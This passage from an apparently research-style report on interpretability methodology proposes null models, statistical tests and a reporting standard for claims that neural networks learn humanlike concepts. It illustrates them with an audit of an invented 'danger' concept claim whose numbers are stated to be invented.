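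Interventions provide much weaker evidence that a model resembles people. An emotion vector can change a model's preferences even if the model's emotion concepts are arranged quite differently from ours, and a successful intervention doesn't make a brain score or a match with human similarity judgments easier to interpret. One exception is when the algorithm being tested is a procedure that people use, such as carrying digits in addition. A convincing success would then suggest that the model reaches its answer by similar steps, though its concept of number could still be very different from ours.

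## The baselines a claim of humanlike concepts needs

Few studies that report humanlike concepts run more than one or two controls, although researchers have already recommended most of the controls these studies need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers test findings against explicit null models and report which ones they chose. Heap and colleagues argue for routine randomized baselines. Parra concludes that brain scores are most informative when reported as gains over a matched reference. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, recommends reporting noise ceilings, simple image statistics and the effects of normalization. Below, this report proposes a graded set of null models, a way to match them to the four kinds of claim, and a reporting standard. These proposals mostly combine the existing recommendations.

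### Eight null models

| Null model | What it keeps | What a trained network's lead over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features and known confounds | Properties such as sentence length, position, word rate or brightness | The score does not come only from those properties |
| Static word vectors or pixels | The content of the input, word by word or pixel by pixel | Combining words or pixels adds something |
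| Weights at initialization | The input and the architecture | Training contributed |
| Random weights matched to trained norms | The input, the architecture and the size of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights matters, not only their size |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | The input, the architecture and the learned token vectors | The trained layers contributed |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Whatever the network had learned by that point | Later training contributed |
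| Same architecture trained on other data | The general effects of training | The particular training data contributed |
| Shuffled labels or pairings | The trained network and the readout | The readout found a real relationship |

Each null model, up to and including the checkpoints, shares more with the trained network than the one before it. Shuffling is different because it leaves the trained network unchanged and breaks its link to the labels or the human data.

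Static word vectors such as GloVe are trained on text, so they are not quite equivalent to pixels, which are raw input. A language model that only matches GloVe may have learned a great deal, but nothing that a much simpler trained system hasn't also learned. The closest equivalent to pixels for text is a list of which words occur.

Norm matching matters because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. In a study of sparse autoencoders, Heap and colleagues found that norm-matched random networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the original untrained networks did, and they suspect that the difference in weight size is the reason. A trained network could therefore score higher than its initialization partly because of the size of its weights. Norm matching preserves only the mean and variance of each weight matrix, so it loses other features, such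 as a few unusually large entries. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would keep those too.

An experiment by Parra shows how much trained embeddings can matter. Parra took four language models trained on computer code and updated only their token embeddings. Updating them on English stories raised the models' brain scores by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.002 for the same amount of further training on each model's own code.

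A model trained on other data is the most informative baseline for some claims, but it is also the hardest to make fair. Parra gave every model the same maximum number of training steps, enough for 6.8 passes through the Python files but only about a third of a pass through the assembly code. Code also differs from English in so many ways that the comparison can't show which feature of English mattered. A closer match would be the original training data with only the relevant material removed, like the version of ImageNet without recognizable faces in the study of face units.

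*The Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of a layer's activations, which take very little compute. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so ridge regression makes the same predictions from the rotated activations as from the originals, unless researchers rescale each activation first. This null model is therefore useless for most brain scores and linear probes, but it suits claims about single units, because rotation mixes the units. If a rotated layer has as many "face units" as the original, nothing is special about the original units.

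### Which claim needs which control

| Null model | Decodable | Similar in geometry | Produced by training | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features and known confounds | Required | Required | Required | – |
| Static word vectors or pixels | Useful | Required | Useful | – |
| Weights at initialization | – | – | Required | Useful |
| Random weights matched to trained norms | – | – | Required | Useful |
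| Trained embeddings with random layers | – | – | Useful | – |
| Partly trained checkpoints | – | – | Useful | Useful |
| Same architecture trained on other data | – | – | Useful | – |
| Shuffled labels or pairings | Required | Required | Required | Useful |

Claims about decoding and geometry don't need an untrained network, because they concern only the trained one. But "the model has learned a humanlike concept" combines at least three claims (that the concept is decodable, that its geometry is humanlike and that training produced it), so it needs the controls for all of them.

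Shuffled pairings cannot replace networks with random weights as the baseline for a claim about training. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbors of each stimulus in different networks. Two untrained networks with the same vision architecture but different random weights shared 83 percent of these neighbors on average, easily enough to pass a test against shuffled pairings. The overlap between a trained network and a random one was near zero, so training changed the local geometry almost completely.

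A use claim requires an intervention, and the null models only help to interpret it, so no row is marked "required" for that claim. Researchers can get a control direction by fitting a probe to shuffled labels. They add this direction to the activations at the same strength as the real one and check whether the model's behavior changes just as much. Tests on a network with random weights show whether a flexible alignment map could have produced the result on its own.

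### Running the comparison

Every network should go through the same analysis, but the layer, the way of combining tokens and the regression penalty should be tuned separately for each one. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) compared transformers that read only the preceding words with transformers that read in both directions. When the researchers represented each sentence in the Pereira2018 dataset by its last token, 51.1 percent of the comparisons significantly favored the models that read in one direction. When they averaged or summed the tokens, or chose the best method for each model, fewer than 10 percent did. A method chosen to suit a trained network could similarly put an untrained one at a disadvantage.

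Each network also needs the same number of candidate layers, because Gröger and colleagues found that searching many layers for the best score inflates that score. If the layers' scores were independent noise, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 48 about 2.2. Researchers should choose the layer using only the training data. Hadidi and colleagues chose layers by their test scores to stay comparable with the 2021 study, but choosing them on separate validation data gave nearly identical results.

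The number of random networks a baseline needs depends partly on the architecture. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) repeated its comparison of vision models and brains with three additional random seeds for each of four architectures. Scores varied less between seeds than between pretrained and random networks overall. Across seeds, they were especially stable for a vision transformer and varied more for the convolutional architectures ResNet and VGG.

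The held-out data should break the link between the concept and its known confounds. If sentence length is a confound, for example, researchers need sentences of the same length in which the concept varies. Holding out whole stories is not enough, because the link between length and the concept carries over to new stories.

Chance also needs measuring. In Leutenegger's analysis of the 720 object photographs, a model that predicted the average training response for every image had a correlation of −0.092, not zero. This happens because, when the held-out images evoke stronger responses than usual, the average over the remaining images is slightly lower than usual. The predictions therefore tend to be low where the responses are high. The effect on the untrained share can be large. With features from a four-by-four grid of image regions, the trained network scored 0.086 and the random one 0.043,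 which is a share of 50 percent if chance is zero. Features assigned to the wrong images scored −0.074. With that as the chance level, the share is

(0.043 + 0.074) / (0.086 + 0.074) = 73 percent.

(The right value is debatable, because the bias shrinks when the features carry a real signal.)

A noise ceiling shows how much these differences matter. For RSA in V1 on the Natural Scenes Dataset, Leutenegger's lower bound on the ceiling was 0.516 when three presentations of each image were averaged. Both networks reached only 10 to 15 percent of it, so even the better one left most of the measurable structure in V1 unexplained.

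Finally, researchers should choose the main analysis before seeing the results and report what happens under reasonable alternatives. Leutenegger compared the trained and random networks on the object photographs using 28 distinct versions of RSA, which differed in how they normalized the data and measured distance. The random network was clearly ahead in 5 versions and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. A researcher who ran only one version could have reported any of these three results in good faith.

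### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons* gives a simple significance test. Researchers analyze the trained network, then analyze B random networks in exactly the same way, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1).

Suppose B is 20 and every random network scores lower than the trained one. Then p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to land in any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 21. First place is the strongest possible result, so 20 random networks can never give a p-value below 1/21. Adding 1 to the count includes the trained network in the ranking. Without it, p would be zero, but 20 draws can't show that a random network never scores that high.

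The test is valid for any number of random networks, B, but when B is small, a single random network that matches the trained one can push p above 0.05. With B = 20, one match raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. Testing 12 layers separately, with the usual correction for 12 tests, would take at least 239 random networks. Comparing each network's best layer takes far fewer because it requires only one test.

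Parra's study compared five English models with only three random ones, which weakened its statistical evidence. Eight models can be divided into groups of five and three in 56 ways, so where all five English models beat all three random ones, a two-sided rank test gives p = 2/56, or 0.036. But the planned test had to use just three random networks to estimate how much such networks vary, and it gave p = 0.145 after correction for 12 tests. Adding more random networks would have been the easiest way to strengthen the study.

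The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. If random networks of some architecture all score between 0.79 and 0.81, a trained network that scores 0.82 will pass the test, even though the untrained networks score almost as high. The test also accounts only for variation in the random weights. A different set of stimuli or another training run could give a different result, so stimuli and training runs need their own error bars.

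### Why subtracting scores is not enough

The training increment can be misleading even when both scores are accurate, because the trained and untrained networks may predict different parts of the data. Variance partitioning separates those parts. Suppose the trained network explains 0.20 of the variance in held-out brain responses, the untrained network explains 0.10, and a regression on both explains 0.22. Then

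- unique to the trained network: 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12
- unique to the untrained network: 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02
- shared: 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.22 = 0.08

The trained network explains 0.20 and the untrained network explains 0.10, so the training increment is 0.10 and the untrained share is 50 percent. However, only 0.08 of what the trained network explains, or 40 percent, is also explained by the untrained network. The trained network therefore explains 0.12 that the untrained one cannot. The training increment is smaller than this because it subtracts the 0.02 that only the untrained network explains.

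Suppose the trained and untrained networks each explain 0.10 of the variance, and together they explain 0.20. The two networks then have no predictive information in common, so training replaced one kind of information with another that was equally useful. But the increment, the trained network's score minus the untrained network's, is zero, and a researcher might conclude from it that training did nothing.

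Partitioning works with explained variance, not with correlations, which don't add up in this way. It also depends on a good joint regression. With limited data, adding a second network can make predictions worse, so that the joint score falls below the trained network's score and the untrained network appears to have a negative unique part. Hadidi and colleagues deal with this by raising the joint score to the language model's own score whenever it falls below it. They also set negative unique contributions to zero. (Their printed formula has "min" where this requires "max". Taken literally, it would never give a value below 100 percent.)

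Another control would be worth adding, though it does not seem to be standard. Some of the trained network's unique part may come from giving the regression more features. Researchers can estimate how much by pairing the untrained network with a second random draw of the same architecture. If one random network explains 0.10 and two together explain 0.115, the extra random features add about 0.015. The trained network's unique part of 0.12 would be far larger than that, but a unique part of 0.02 would not be convincing.

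The shared part is variance that a random network can also predict, but training may still have affected it. The trained network may have discarded some of that information early in training and relearned it in another form.

### What to report

A paper that claims a model learned a humanlike concept should report:

- which of the four claims it makes, and which null models it used for each
- how the researchers set the random weights, including their scale, the normalization statistics and any parts they left trained, such as the embeddings or the tokenizer
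- the trained, untrained and chance scores and the noise ceiling, along with the training increment, the untrained share and the spread across random networks
- the number of random networks and the p-value from the test against them
- the variance partition, if the score is explained variance
- how the researchers split the data, and how many layers, penalties and ways of combining tokens they tried for each network
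- the explanations that the controls leave open

*The Dead Salmons* already recommends the last item. It also recommends stating whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and how much the best explanation still gets wrong. Leutenegger's recommendations cover the normalization statistics and the noise ceiling. This report adds separate scores for chance and for random weights, the untrained share, and the partition between trained and untrained networks.

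### An audit of an invented claim

Suppose a team announces that a 12-layer language model "has learned a humanlike concept of danger". The numbers here are invented. The team wrote 800 one-sentence descriptions of situations, half of which human judges considered dangerous. A linear probe on the model's best layer told the two kinds apart with 88 percent accuracy on a shuffled split, where guessing would give 50. The model's similarities between sentences also correlated at 0.36 with human similarity judgments. When the team added the probe's direction to the model's activations, the model advised caution more often.

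The announcement claims that danger is decodable, that its geometry is humanlike, and that training produced that geometry. The last experiment adds a claim about the model's use of the concept.

The auditors first look for confounds. The dangerous sentences are a little longer, and many contain words like "fire" or "knife". The auditors write 400 pairs of new sentences in which the same words describe a safe situation and a dangerous one. One pair is "The snake is in the tank and the keys are on the bed" and "The keys are in the tank and the snake is on the bed." They keep each pair together when they split the data, and no object in the test sentences appears in the training sentences. A classifier that only counts words must give both members of a pair the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time.

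They then fit a new probe for every network, choosing its layer and penalty on the training data alone.

| System | Accuracy on original sentences | Accuracy on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 61% | 50% |
| Word counts | 77% | 50% |
| Average of static word vectors | 82% | 50% |
| Weights at initialization (average of 20) | 74% | 52% |
| Norm-matched random weights (average of 20) | 75% | 52% |
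| Trained embeddings, random layers (average of 20) | 80% | 56% |
| Same architecture trained on code | 76% | 53% |
| Trained model, shuffled labels | 50% | 50% |
| Trained model | 88% | 71% |
| Agreement among people | 95% | 92% |

On the original sentences, the untrained share is 24/38, or 63 percent, and static word vectors come within 6 points of the model. The published 88 percent is therefore poor evidence that the model has anything beyond a good vocabulary. On the matched pairs, the model's accuracy falls to 71 percent, but this score is much better evidence of learning, because the untrained share falls to 2/21, or about 10 percent, and none of the 20 random networks of each type reaches 71 percent (p = 0.048 for each type).

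The model scores 15 points higher than the networks with trained embeddings, which shows that the trained layers contribute. It also scores higher than the code model, which suggests that the training text matters, though a single model trained on code is weak evidence. The model scores halfway between guessing and the human level.

The evidence for the geometry claim is weaker. The model's geometry correlates with human similarity judgments at 0.36, compared with an average of 0.21 for the random networks and 0.35 for static word vectors. The noise ceiling is 0.60. Training did make the model's geometry more humanlike, but static word vectors match the human judgments about as well, so ordinary word meanings are enough to explain the resemblance.

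The result doesn't support the claim that the model uses the concept the probe detects. Pushing the model along the probe's direction increased the share of answers advising caution by 4 percentage points, but directions from probes fitted to shuffled labels increased it by 3 to 5 points. Pushing the model in almost any direction seems to make it more cautious.

The team could justifiably write, "Training made the difference between dangerous and safe situations partly readable from the model's activations, even when the wording was the same. But the model's similarity judgments were no more humanlike than those of static word vectors, and we found no evidence that it uses the information about danger."

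### Objections to untrained baselines

**A match from architecture may itself be humanlike.** If architecture stands in for what evolution built into brains, an untrained network may score well because it shares something important with them. Heap and colleagues similarly concede that a random network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that a sparse autoencoder may accurately describe that computation. An untrained baseline cannot rule out these possibilities, so a high untrained score is not a reason to dismiss the match. It does change the claim from one about learning to one about architecture, which researchers can test by comparing architectures and controlling for simple features of the input.

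*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) gives some reason for caution about how much to infer from such a match. Some untrained vision models matched neural recordings to a degree, and architectures with stronger built-in assumptions, such as ResNet, started with a closer match. But every model started with almost no match to human behavior. The paper concludes that the early neural match came from architecture, not learned behavior. This shows that a model can match neural recordings without behaving anything like a human. It doesn't refute the objection, because an architecture could provide a brain-like starting point that becomes useful only with training.

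The choice of initialization and normalization changes the null model, sometimes enough to move an untrained language model's brain score from well above zero to about zero. *The Dead Salmons* argues that different null models answer different questions and that papers should report their choice. Reporting alone would still let a researcher pick a null model that is easy to beat. A stricter rule, proposed here, is to run at least the architecture's standard initialization and a norm-matched version, and to compare the trained model with whichever scores higher.

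**Beating a random network is a low bar.** *The Dead Salmons* also calls it that. A trained network can beat every random one while several incompatible explanations fit it equally well, and comparing it with more random networks won't show which is right. The paper recommends asking richer questions about the network, usually through more targeted interventions, and reporting all the explanations that remain. However, many published results have not yet cleared the low bar, and a result that fails this comparison doesn't need a more sophisticated test.

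**Large models can be randomized without training.** According to the paper, null models for methods applied to a finished model need no training, which answers the objection that large models take too much compute to randomize. Several need at most one pass through the network, and 20 random draws are enough for a test. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the control is practical for fairly large models. It randomized four models that process images and text, the largest with 8 billion parameters, by redrawing the weights of the language model and of the component that connects it to the image encoder. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64–88 percent to 12–24 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

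The random-weight control was meant to explain why an internal alignment score stayed high when the models received noise. With random weights, the score fell from a range of 0.745–0.987 to 0.615–0.736, and the paper concludes that the inflated score comes from the trained weights, not from a generic property of the architecture. That conclusion is too strong for at least one model, whose score fell only from 0.745 to 0.669. Without a chance level for the score, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 0.669 comes from the architecture.

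The reply about compute is also less convincing for some methods. A sparse autoencoder needs its own training run for every random network, so 20 of them could take a lot of compute. Training the same architecture on other data takes as much compute as training the original. Outside researchers can't randomize a model they reach only through a company's interface, but they can still run the word-count and confound baselines.

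### Alternative views

*The Dead Salmons* also answers five broader positions, one of which is that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The paper points out that many of the better methods so far, such as restrained probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Recognizing them as statistical remedies would make them easier to apply consistently.

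Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements one algorithm and that the goal is to find it. The paper does not dispute this, but argues that the evidence must then single out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest of the competing explanations. That often helps, but not when two explanations are symmetric, as when a network computes its answer through two interchangeable pathways.

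Another group treats explanations as descriptive statistics of what a network does. The paper finds this compatible with its own approach when the question is about observation. But many interpretability claims are about what would happen under an intervention, and those need a causal analysis. Pragmatic engineers judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper shares that aim but notes that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null model.

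The paper exempts exploratory research from its framework because work that produces hypotheses without testing them does not need a formal null model. It also exempts studies of whether people find an explanation understandable, because these do not test whether the explanation is right about the network, and a clear explanation can be wrong. The framework does not cover systems without a fixed distribution of inputs, because it defines a correct explanation relative to such a distribution.
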